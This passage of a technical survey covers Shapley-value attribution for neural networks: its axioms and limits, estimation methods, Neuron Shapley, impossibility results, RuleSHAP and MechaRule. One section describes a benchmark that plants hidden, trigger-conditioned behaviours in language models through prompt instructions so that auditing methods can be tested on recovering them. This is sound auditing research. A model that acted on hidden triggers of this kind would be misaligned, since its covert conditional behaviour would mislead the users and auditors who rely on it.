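- Additivity: if a game's payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, each player's value is the sum of its values in those two games.

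*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) illustrates a practical use of additivity with the example of several hospitals that use the same model but cannot share patient data. Each hospital can calculate the neurons' scores on its own patients, and the sum of each neuron's scores is its score for all the hospitals together.

Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the payoff has all four properties. The proof starts with simple games, in which the payoff is 1 if a coalition includes everyone in some group $R$ and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group never change the payoff, so they get 0. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and since the shares must add up to 1, each member gets $1/|R|$. Any other game is a weighted sum of these, so additivity fixes every player's value.

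### Why a score is not a rule

Suppose a network outputs 1 if neurons A and B are both intact, and 0 otherwise. If both are removed and A is restored first, A adds nothing and B then adds 1. If B is restored first, the credits are reversed. The Shapley value averages each neuron's credit over the two orders, so each gets 0.5.

Suppose the output is 1 if either neuron is intact. Whichever neuron joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 again. The rules "A and B" and "A or B" therefore produce identical scores, even though ablating A alone changes the output to 0 in the AND network and has no effect in the OR network.

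The interaction $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\})$ can separate the two cases, since it is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that individual scores cannot show whether two neurons are redundant, and suggest analysing pairs. But a large network has far too many pairs to analyse them all, and a rule may involve three or more neurons.

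Some interactions disappear from the scores completely. Ghorbani and Zou say the Shapley formula accounts for interactions such as two neurons that help when both are present or both are absent and do harm when only one is present. The formula does include this interaction, but adding either neuron first does as much harm as adding it second does good, so both neurons get 0, the same score as neurons that do nothing.

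A Shapley score also doesn't specify an activation threshold. If neuron 7 has a score of 0.5, the output could need that neuron's activation to be above 0.5, above 5, or below 0.1.

### Three games that share a name

Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP in 2017 for methods that explain a model's prediction with approximate Shapley values. Researchers now use the name for at least three different games.

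| Game | Players | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Input game | Variables or words in the model's input | The model's prediction |
| Ablation game | Neurons | The network's output or accuracy when the neurons outside the coalition are ablated |
| Surrogate game | Columns in a table of activations | The prediction of a simpler model trained on the table |

In the input game, the variables in a coalition keep their current values and the others take values from a baseline, such as the training data. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes the version for Transformers, whose players are tokens (words or pieces of words). It also defines games whose payoff comes from attention weights, the numbers that set how much a token draws on each of the others. Scores from those games describe the model's attention, which may not match what drives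 its prediction.

Only the ablation game intervenes on neurons. The surrogate game can look very similar because it also gives neurons scores, but the researcher changes only the simpler model's inputs. For example, *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses SHAP values to rank a language model's attention heads by their contribution to a logistic-regression classifier. A head with a high score helps the classifier make its prediction, but the language model might perform just as well without it.

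Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, also define the game on a surrogate model, a linear classifier trained to recognise a concept, such as "mammal", from an image network's activations. They keep the activations of some neurons, randomise the rest, retrain the classifier, and measure how its output changes when they add one more neuron. In one layer of VGG-19, neuron 445 had the highest score for several concepts, including "animal" and "mammal", although the network's training labels were much narrower. Wang and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over inputs, so a neuron that counts against a concept also gets a positive score, and the scores no longer add up to the total credit being divided.

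The surrogate and ablation games can easily give the same neuron different scores. For example, a neuron that predicts the model's mistakes without helping to cause them may get a high score in the surrogate game and 0 in the ablation game.

Some methods calculate SHAP values for one layer at a time, treating that layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network. The payoff is the network's own output, so these methods are closer to the ablation game than to the surrogate game. Ghorbani and Zou object that they leave out interactions between neurons in different layers. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) applies two layer-level SHAP methods, along with single-neuron ablation and three other methods, to language models used in clinical neuroscience.

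### Estimating the values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the payoff of every coalition. Twenty players can form about a million coalitions. Ghorbani and Zou's largest experiment had 17,216 players, for which the number of coalitions has more than 5,000 digits.

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over random ones. Each order takes about $n$ runs and provides one measurement for every player. In the AND example, neuron A's credit is 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half, so the estimate from 100 random orders is typically off by about 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders. A simple trick is to use each order together with its reverse. Neuron A then joins first in one and last in the other, and two orders give exactly 0.5. (Larger games don't work out so neatly, but the trick often reduces the error.)

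KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into fitting a line. It looks for the values that minimise

$$\sum_{S} w_S \Big( \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - v(S) \Big)^2, \qquad w_S = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

and that add up to the full team's payoff. The sum covers every coalition except the empty one and the full team. With all of these coalitions, the answer is exactly the Shapley values, and in practice KernelSHAP uses a random sample. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With 10 players, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five has about 0.0014.

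For two neurons, KernelSHAP shows why AND and OR get the same scores. In both cases, the fitted model predicts 0.5 when only one neuron is present. The true output is 0 for AND and 1 for OR, so the prediction is too high by 0.5 for AND and too low by 0.5 for OR, and no sum of separate scores can do better.

Rozemberczki and colleagues report that KernelSHAP has a small bias but much less random error than an unbiased version. Sampling each coalition together with its complement (all the players it leaves out) makes it converge about ten times faster.

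Both approaches take a lot of computation when every payoff requires running a large network on many examples. Ghorbani and Zou add two ways to stop early. One is to remove units from the full network in a random order, stop when accuracy falls below a set level, and count the contributions of all the remaining units as zero. Removing about 10% of the units at random breaks Inception-v3, an image classifier, so stopping there avoids more than 90% of the runs.

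The other shortcut treats the search for important units as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm allocates a limited number of trials among options. It keeps a confidence interval for each unit's score and stops sampling a unit once its interval is clearly above or below the 100th-highest score. In a smaller network, this took 8.7% as many samples as ordinary permutation sampling, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

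The Shapley formula averages a unit's contribution over coalitions of every size. But when a network fails after losing only a small share of its units, nearly all of the credit comes from coalitions that include about 90% of the units or more. The scores then mostly measure what a unit adds when a small share of the others is missing.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou were the first to estimate these values for a large image network. Their players are filters, units that respond to the same pattern at every position in an image. They ablate a filter by replacing its output with the filter's average output over a set of images, and the payoff is the network's accuracy. For Inception-v3, they used 25,000 images to estimate the values and a different 25,000 to test the results. The calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

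Accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the 10 filters with the highest scores reduced it from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

The Shapley scores identified important filters better than random selection did, and better than stronger alternatives. Reducing accuracy to the level of guessing took about twice as many removals when filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a method based on gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each activation). To score filters for a single class, Ghorbani and Zou defined the payoff as the share of that class's images that the network recognised. After they removed the top 10 filters for "carousel" by Shapley value, the network recognised 20% of carousels, compared with 64% after they removed the top 10 by conductance. The Shapley ranking was also better than one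 based on removing each filter alone.

In another experiment, the payoff was the accuracy of a network that classifies faces by gender, on a data set with equal numbers of photographs from four groups. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Half of the photographs were used to choose the filters and the other half to test the change.

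The results are good evidence that the ranking finds filters whose removal changes the payoff, but much weaker evidence about what the filters do, because the test is the same kind of ablation that produced the scores. Ghorbani and Zou looked at the images that activate the top filters most strongly. One of the filters for "dumbbell" responds to shapes like dumbbells, but another responds to people with visible arms, probably because they often appear in photographs with dumbbells.

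### Multi-perturbation analysis of larger models

Dixit and colleagues apply the ablation game to several kinds of network with Multi-perturbation Shapley-value Analysis (MSA), which uses permutation sampling. The payoff can be a whole image instead of a single number, in which case each unit gets one score per pixel.

Their first experiment used small networks with 200 hidden neurons that classify handwritten digits. They trained some with a penalty on large weights and some without, then ablated neurons by setting their activations to 0. With the 40 highest-scoring neurons removed, the penalised networks did no better than guessing, while the unpenalised networks still classified about half of the digits correctly. The penalty had made the networks rely on fewer neurons. In unpenalised networks with up to about 50 hidden neurons, the size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation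 with its score, so weight size is not always a good proxy for a neuron's importance.

They also applied MSA to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model. The players were its 256 experts, large blocks of the network that each process only some of the tokens. The tasks were arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert in the first layer mattered far more than the others on every task. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16%, but removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

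Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic scores on harder mathematical word problems, of which the full model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one high-scoring expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The scores therefore carried over to problems not used to calculate them, although the original arithmetic tasks had only 30 examples each.

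This calculation used 1,000 random orders and took almost nine days on one high-end graphics processor. At the same speed, 1,000 orders of 100,000 neurons would take more than nine years. For large models, researchers therefore have to score big blocks, score a small selection of neurons, or use approximations that need fewer runs. Dixit and colleagues also point out that MSA shows what a unit contributes but not how.

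### The replacement value

An ablation score depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every input and the next layer relies on that value. Replacing it with its average changes nothing, so the neuron scores 0. Replacing it with 0 might break the network and give the neuron a very high score.

The choice can also produce scores that reflect activations that never occur in an ordinary run. Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that multiplies three inputs by 1, 2 and 3, adds the results, subtracts 1, and outputs zero if the total is negative. With inputs of −1, 2 and −1, the total is −1, so the neuron outputs zero. The inputs still get Shapley values of about −0.17, 1.33 and −1.17, because the second input would have activated the neuron if the others had been 0.

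A contribution always has to be relative to something, so this isn't a fatal problem. Ghorbani and Zou use a neuron's average activation as the replacement value because it keeps the typical signal to later layers the same. Studies that use different replacement values measure different things, and a ranking is more convincing if it stays about the same when the replacement value changes.

### Correlated neurons

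When two neurons nearly always have the same activation, a surrogate, like the LASSO in RuleFit, may use either one, and the one it uses can get all of the credit.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this problem has no complete solution. When variables are correlated, equally good models can rank them differently. No ranking can at once reflect each of these models, stay the same across all of them, and order every pair of variables. The size of the problem depends on the kind of model. For boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the scores of two variables with correlation $\rho$, which is about 5 to 1 when $\rho$ is 0.9. For the LASSO, the ratio is infinite because it can drop one of the variables.

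The ablation game keeps the network the same throughout, so refitting cannot swap credit between neurons, and the symmetry axiom guarantees equal scores for interchangeable neurons. But if any one of ten neurons is enough for an output, each gets only 0.1, and a researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring neurons might discard all ten. Ablating one of two neurons that normally rise and fall together may also put the network in a state that no real input would produce.

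### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a score can predict what happens when an input changes slightly. Its theorem covers every method that is "complete" and "linear", including SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function.

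Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether raising a variable would increase or decrease the output. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising an increase and specificity the chance of recognising a decrease, each for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the score and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

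Suppose a model has only one variable, with a current value of 1 and a baseline value of 0, and its output is 5 at both values. Completeness requires the variable's score to be 0. The output could still be rising steeply, falling steeply or flat at 1, because the score depends only on the outputs at these two values.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values away from the current one and that the model can bend sharply between them, as most neural networks can. It describes only the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on eight data sets. SHAP performed about as well as guessing, both at predicting the direction of a change and at identifying which variables mattered locally. Simpler methods, such as gradients, could do better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

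They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. A researcher who wants to know the effect of ablating neuron 7 should therefore ablate it. The theorem doesn't cover players with only two settings, such as intact and ablated, but AND and OR show the same problem there. Both neurons score 0.5 in each function, but ablating one of them changes the output of AND and not of OR. Shapley values are still useful for choosing which of thousands of neurons to test first.

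### Scores that conflict with logic

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with rules. It calls a variable relevant to a prediction if the variable appears in at least one minimal rule for that prediction. A minimal rule is a set of the input's current values that guarantees the prediction, but would no longer do so if any value were dropped.

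In one example, a function has four yes-or-no inputs. Its output is "yes" when exactly two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are "yes" and $x_4$ is also "yes". When all four inputs are "yes", the output is "no", and the only minimal rule that explains it is "if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all yes, then no". $x_4$ is irrelevant here because the rule holds whatever its value. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 that each of the three relevant inputs gets.

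This happens because Shapley values average over other possible inputs. When $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ can vary, $x_4$ often decides the output, and it gets credit for those cases even though none of them is the input being explained.

An earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), found conflicts like this by searching through small functions. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such conflicts exist for any larger number of variables, but not that they are common. With four variables, their lower bound on the number of functions in which an irrelevant variable gets a nonzero score is below 256, out of 65,536 possible functions. They describe their bounds as loose, so the true number may be much higher. They also disclose that the NeurIPS conference rejected the paper in 2023, and recommend reading the public reviews.

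Their examples assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, and a different assumption would change the scores. The more basic reply is that relevance concerns what guarantees the prediction for one exact input, whereas the Shapley value also depends on the model's predictions for other inputs. In the example, a rule for this one input should leave out $x_4$, but rules for the whole table need it because it appears in every minimal rule for "yes".

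## What happens when Shapley values guide the rule learner?

Shapley values can show which variables a rule learner should try first, even though they can't distinguish "A and B" from "A or B". *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) adds this guidance to RuleFit, which collects candidate rules from many small trees and discards most of them using a LASSO penalty. The new method, RuleSHAP, favours variables with high SHAP values at both stages.

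(Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, use the name RuleSHAP for a different method, which fits its rules first and calculates Shapley values, with margins of error, afterwards.)

RuleSHAP works on scored properties of prompts and answers, not on neurons. A typical rule is "if the topic is uncommon and positive, the explanation is longer". In 1990s terminology, this makes it a pedagogical method, and it can audit models whose internals are not public. It runs on any table that suits RuleFit, and Sovrano and colleagues use it inside MechaRule, their method for tying rules to neurons.

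### From text to a table

Each row of the table is a topic, such as "micro-algae for CO₂ absorption". The researcher asks a language model to explain the topic and separately asks the same model to score it from 1 to 5 on 11 properties. These include how common the topic is on the web, how positively people portray it, and how controversial and interdisciplinary it is. The 11 scores are the table's variables.

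Seven more columns describe the explanation. Ordinary software computes four of them: length in characters, sentiment, subjectivity, and the Gunning fog index, which is higher for text that is harder to read. For the other three, the language model rates how far the explanation overloads the reader, oversimplifies, or frames the topic in a slanted way. RuleSHAP uses one of these columns at a time as its target.

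### The algorithm

RuleSHAP first calculates a SHAP value for every variable on every topic. This requires the output that would result if some of the scores dropped to a baseline, which here is the lowest value in the table. Nobody can give a language model a list of 11 scores and ask for the matching explanation, so RuleSHAP looks up the topic with the nearest scores, choosing at random among ties, and uses its recorded output. Sovrano checked 24,576 of these lookups and found that the choice among tied topics made little difference. But even the nearest topic may have quite different scores from the ones required, and Sovrano claims no formal bound on the resulting error.

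RuleSHAP then combines each variable's values into one number. If $\phi_{i,k}$ is the SHAP value of variable $i$ on topic $k$, and $m_i$ is the average of $|\phi_{i,k}|$ over all $N$ topics, the number is

$$g_i = m_i + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(|\phi_{i,k}| - m_i\big)^2}$$

The first part is the mean absolute value, and the second is the standard deviation of the absolute values. Dividing each $g_i$ by the total over all variables gives weights that add up to 1.

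Adding the standard deviation raises the score of variables that matter a lot on a few topics. Suppose there are ten topics, and variable A has a SHAP value of 1 on all of them. Variable B has a value of 5 on one topic and 0 on the rest. B's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5, so it scores 2. A's mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0, so it scores 1. Sovrano chose this formula because it ranked the right variables higher than the mean or the maximum did on the test described below. The test is therefore not completely independent of the method's design.

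In the second step, RuleSHAP grows the trees with XGBoost, a popular implementation of boosting. Each level of a tree considers only about one variable, drawn at random according to the weights, and XGBoost tries every threshold on that variable. The weights strongly affect the chance that a tree picks both variables needed for a two-condition rule. If all 11 variables are equally likely, the first two levels use the right pair with a probability of $2 \times (1/11)^2$, or about 1.7%. If the two variables have weights of 0.4 each, the probability is $2 \times 0.4^2$, or 32%. Sovrano proves that this kind of sampling makes relevant variables more likely to be drawn, but it doesn't guarantee that a tree finds the right thresholds or that the rule survives the next step.

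That step is a LASSO with a different penalty for each rule. Write $\rho_{r_j}$ for the average weight of the variables in rule $j$. With $v$ as the list of target values and $X$ as a table of ones and zeros that records which rules fire on which topics, RuleSHAP looks for the rule weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\|v - Xw\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \frac{|w_j|}{\rho_{r_j} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose commonality and positivity have weights of 0.4 each and technical complexity has 0.02. A rule about the first two has a penalty of 2.5 per unit of weight. Adding an unnecessary test on technical complexity raises this to about 3.7, and a rule about technical complexity alone has a penalty of 50.

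The average can also disadvantage a correct rule. If positivity's weight were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the two-variable rule would have a penalty of 4, while a rule about commonality alone would still have a penalty of 2.5. The LASSO would then tend to select the simpler, incomplete rule. Sovrano notes that the theory behind penalties of this form assumes informative weights, and that its guarantees fail if the SHAP values are misleading.

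Finally, RuleSHAP ranks the surviving rules by the absolute value of their weights, $|w_j|$. RuleFit multiplies this value by $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the rule's coverage. If two rules have the same weight, RuleFit rates one that fires on half of the topics about five times as important as one that fires on 1% of them. Sovrano drops this factor because a harmful behaviour may affect only a few topics. But without it, a rule that fits a few odd topics can also rank high.

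### A test with known answers

Normally nobody knows which rules a language model really follows, so it is hard to tell whether a rule learner has found them. Sovrano gets around this by planting behaviours. A short program checks each topic's scores and, when they meet a certain condition (the trigger), adds an instruction to the model's prompt. There are three planted behaviours:

- Single-condition: if commonality is at most 4, the model writes one short sentence. Otherwise, it writes several paragraphs.
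- Conjunctive: if commonality is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3, the model writes several paragraphs. If positivity is at least 4, it also writes about the topic with scepticism and frustration.
- Non-convex: the model does everything in the conjunctive behaviour and also uses convoluted language if the interdisciplinarity score is 1, 3 or 5.

The last trigger is "non-convex" because it has gaps: scores of 2 and 4 don't set it off.

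Each behaviour changes several output columns, and a rule learner has to find the trigger for each column separately. This gives 14 pairs of trigger and output, of which 3 are single-condition, 5 are conjunctive and 6 are non-convex. The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, so there were 70 pairs to find. Each model suggested its own topics about climate, health and gender equality. After near-duplicates were removed, the number of topics ranged from 4,180 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 10,544 for the smaller Llama model.

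The main score is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A pair scores 1 if the exact trigger is the first rule in the ranking, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. MRR at 1 counts only first place, so it is the share of pairs for which the top rule is the exact trigger. This is a strict form of recall, because the rule learner has to both find the exact trigger and rank it first.

RuleSHAP had an MRR at 1 of 0.571, compared with 0.314 for RuleFit and 0 for ordinary decision trees. The table below converts the scores into numbers of triggers and also includes RuleFit with XGBoost in place of its usual boosting method, and two versions of RuleSHAP that each lack one of the SHAP-based steps.

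| Method | Single-condition (of 15) | Conjunctive (of 25) | Non-convex (of 30) | All (of 70) | Rules returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,755 |
| RuleFit | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 | 8,857 |
| RuleFit with XGBoost | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 13,660 |
| RuleSHAP without weighted sampling | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 9,319 |
| RuleSHAP without weighted penalty | 10 | 13 | 10 | 33 | 10,379 |
| RuleSHAP | 10 | 18 | 12 | 40 | 7,757 |

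RuleSHAP improved most over RuleFit on conjunctive triggers, finding 18 where RuleFit found 8. Both methods did worse on the non-convex behaviour. This behaviour adds an instruction to the conjunctive one, and the addition seems to have made the conjunctive triggers harder to find as well.

Some of the failures may be due to the models, because the benchmark counts a trigger as real if the program sent the instruction, whether or not the model followed it. For the convoluted-language instruction, the correlation between interdisciplinarity and reading difficulty reached 0.85 in the larger Llama model but was 0.06 in the smaller one. RuleSHAP found just one of the smaller model's six non-convex pairs. Where it failed, it usually had a rule for the right output and direction of effect, but with at least one wrong test or threshold.

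RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit is smaller on outputs that don't rely on a model's judgement. For length, subjectivity and reading difficulty, RuleSHAP found 22 of 30 triggers and RuleFit found 17. For the three scores that the models gave their own explanations, RuleSHAP found 18 of 40 and RuleFit found 5. So 13 of RuleSHAP's 18 extra triggers involve these scores, which Sovrano treats as supplementary because a model may judge its own text in a biased or circular way.

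The test is also easier than a real audit because every trigger depends only on variables in the table. If a model treated topics differently because of a property that nobody had scored, RuleSHAP could at best find a rule about a correlated property.

### Which step helps?

Most of the improvement comes from the weighted sampling. Without it, RuleSHAP found 13 triggers, the same number as RuleFit with XGBoost, which doesn't use SHAP values. The weighted penalty alone reduced the number of rules but didn't change the number of top-ranked triggers, since a better penalty can't help if the right rule is not among the candidates. Added to the weighted sampling, the penalty raised the number of triggers from 33 to 40.

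This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the SHAP values. Sovrano describes RuleFit with XGBoost as equivalent to RuleSHAP with all the weights set to 1. If so, its trees must use one randomly chosen variable at each level, which is a serious handicap. Ordinary RuleFit doesn't have this restriction and found 22 triggers, so a fairer estimate of the benefit is the increase from 22 to 40.

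It's also unclear why the SHAP values help. Sovrano suggests they help because they account for coalitions of variables. But RuleSHAP uses only one number per variable, which doesn't show which variables work together. A simpler score, such as each variable's correlation with the output, might guide the sampling equally well, but none of the comparisons above tests this.

The weights don't have to be very accurate. For the single-condition behaviour in the smaller Llama model, the only relevant variable, commonality, came seventh of 11 in the SHAP ranking, but RuleSHAP still ranked the exact trigger first for two of the three outputs. A variable with a low weight appears in some trees, and one good tree is enough to add the right rule to the candidates.

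### Too many rules

RuleSHAP returned 7,757 rules for the five models, or about 1,550 per model. Even if these had included all 70 planted triggers, more than 99% of the rules would not have been triggers. RuleFit returned 8,857, so the SHAP values reduced the number of rules by only about an eighth.

Some of the extra rules may describe real habits the models had before the experiment, and others are variations on the trigger. In GPT-4o's non-convex test, the top rule for longer explanations was "commonality at most 0.5 and positivity above 0.5". The thresholds appear to be scores divided by 5, so 0.5 separates 2 from 3, and the rule is exactly the planted trigger. The third rule was the same except for an added test, "interdisciplinarity above 0.5". Someone who didn't know the trigger would have to work out whether the two rules described one behaviour or two.

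In practice, people would read only the top few rules. Scoring the first ten rules instead of just the first raises RuleSHAP's average MRR only from 0.57 to about 0.62. These averages imply that for roughly 20 of the 70 pairs, the exact trigger wasn't among the first ten rules.

RuleSHAP builds its candidate rules and chooses among them using the same topics. Spadaccini and colleagues warn that this makes rules look better than they are, because the trees fit the rules to the same data that the regression then uses to evaluate them. Their method reduces the problem by growing the trees on simulated outcomes, with new random noise for each tree.

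### Different rules that fit equally well

Sovrano also measured how well the topics on which the top rule fires match those on which the trigger fires. The two methods were almost equal on this measure, with a median MCC of 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, although RuleSHAP's top rule was the exact trigger nearly twice as often.

This can happen because the variables are related. Suppose a table has 8,000 topics, and the planted trigger, "uncommon and positive", fires on 1,000 of them. A rule learner returns "uncommon, positive and not negative". Few topics are both positive and negative, so this rule might fire on 900 of the 1,000 topics and on no others. Its MCC would be 0.94, but it would score zero for exact recovery because the trigger doesn't include "not negative". The two rules give different results on only 100 topics, so only those topics could be used to tell which rule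 is right.

Exact recovery is therefore too strict for some purposes. Either rule is good enough for predicting which explanations will be unusually long. But someone who wants to know what the program checks, or what would happen to a topic that is both positive and negative, needs the right rule. A rule can also make many mistakes at the median MCC of 0.76. For example, a rule that fired on 600 of the trigger's 1,000 topics and on no others would miss two in five of them and still have an MCC of about 0.75.

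The two measures are hard to reconcile completely. RuleSHAP's top rule counted as an exact match for more than half of the pairs, so the median MCC would be 1 if every exact match reproduced its trigger perfectly. At least some exact matches must be looser than that. GPT-4o's results include an exact match for the convoluted-language trigger, but no single AND of thresholds is true for scores of 1, 3 and 5 and false for 2 and 4, so a rule for part of the trigger presumably counted.

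### Models without planted behaviours

Sovrano then ran RuleSHAP on the models' ordinary explanations. Some of the top rules are unsurprising. For example, topics with a positive image get more positive explanations. Other rules are more informative. GPT-4o's text about common topics was longer but easier to read, while GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama model wrote text that was harder to read about socially controversial topics. Sovrano also checked the smaller Llama model's rules on topics RuleSHAP hadn't seen, and their effects nearly always had the same direction.

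A rule like this can also determine when to add an instruction to the prompt. One rule for the smaller Llama model linked high subjectivity to topics that the model scored as conceptually dense, uncommon, very negative and not very neutral. When Sovrano added an instruction to write objectively only for the 173 topics that matched the rule, their average subjectivity fell from 0.53 to 0.15. This shows that the instruction works on those topics. It's weaker evidence for the rule itself, since the same instruction might reduce subjectivity just as much on other topics. Sovrano recommends treating the extracted rules as hypotheses for an audit to test by changing the prompts, not as causal mechanisms.

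### Scoring the rules instead of the variables

Shapley values can also help choose among rules that already exist. In *From MLPs to Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie do this with networks trained on medical data. They train a decision tree to imitate each network and turn the tree's branches into rules, which gives 14 rules for diagnosing breast cancer and 31 for diabetes. The rules are the players in their Shapley game, and a coalition's payoff is the prediction made by its rules. They keep only the rules with the largest scores.

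| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Rules chosen by Shapley value | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

The percentages are accuracies. Four rules are far easier to read than RuleSHAP's hundreds, but the tasks are very different. The breast-cancer data have 569 cases and two possible answers, and the rules were few mainly because a small tree had already limited their number. This method also can't recover a rule that the tree missed, whereas RuleSHAP's weighted sampling can bring new rules into the search.

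For breast cancer, a simpler method would have chosen nearly the same rules. Alsowail and colleagues also removed each rule in turn and measured the accuracy of the rest. Only three removals lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point or more, and those three rules are among the four with the highest Shapley values. Removing one of them lowered accuracy from 89% to 36%, a far larger drop than for either of the other two.

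One possible reason accuracy rises when most of the rules are gone is that some extracted rules conflict with better ones. Removing three of these gave 11 rules with the same 92% accuracy. But Alsowail and colleagues found those three by trying all 469 ways to remove one, two or three rules, and they don't state which patients they used to compare the results. The accuracies they list for single removals all fit whole numbers of patients out of 171, which is 30% of 569 and a common size for a test set. If these were the test patients, they used the same patients to choose the 11 rules and to score them. With 171 patients, the improvement from 89% to 92% is a difference of about five patients.

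## How can a rule be tied to the neurons that cause the behaviour?

RuleSHAP's rules don't mention the network's neurons. MechaRule, which Sovrano and colleagues presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, ties each rule to a single neuron. It searches for neurons whose ablation changes a model's answers, then learns a rule for each neuron to predict which answers its ablation will change. It builds on an earlier study of how language models do arithmetic.

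### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method, like the column addition that children learn, or by memorising answers. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and concluded that the models do neither. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, and many of them slightly raise the scores of answers that fit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

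For example, one neuron in layer 24 is most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron responds to results that end in 8, and a third to results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each pattern fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all three, so it gets the highest total score.

To find the important neurons, they used activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of the model's performance. They looked only at layers from 16 onwards because a simple classifier could not reliably recover the answer from the model's internal state in earlier layers.

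They then defined several kinds of pattern by hand, such as ranges and remainders. A neuron matched a pattern if the prompts that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that fit the pattern. By this test, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one pattern. This figure is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the kinds of pattern by looking at the neurons.

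Ablation gives stronger evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other patterns still supported the right answer. Ablating neurons for several patterns that fit the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't fit.

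The model's mistakes don't seem to come from a shortage of relevant neurons. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including some that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, or whether the sum is even.

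The 2024 study took its patterns from a fixed list, and its method suits single-token answers. Sovrano and colleagues wanted to remove both restrictions, so MechaRule learns the patterns and measures only whether the final answer is right.

### From a first rule to a rule for each neuron

Sovrano and colleagues used every addition, subtraction and multiplication of two numbers from 0 to 299, and every division of two numbers from 1 to 299, which makes about 359,000 prompts. Qwen2-7B answered 71.8% of them correctly, Qwen2-1.5B 55.2%, and GPT-J, an older model, 2.0%. (The paper's other main task concerns safety refusals, and some of the totals below include it.)

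MechaRule has four steps:

1. Learn rules that separate the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Use gradients to make a shortlist of neurons.
3. Ablate groups of neurons from the shortlist, and split the groups that matter until single neurons are left.
4. For each neuron found, learn a rule that predicts when ablating it flips the answer between right and wrong.

The first step needs a list of predicates. Some are written by hand, and a language model proposes the rest by comparing successes with failures. It suggests tests such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". A program must be able to compute each test. RuleSHAP then searches for ANDs of these predicates, using SHAP values to help rank them, and MechaRule joins the best ANDs with OR as long as each addition raises the MCC. The SHAP values are not used to decide which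 neurons matter.

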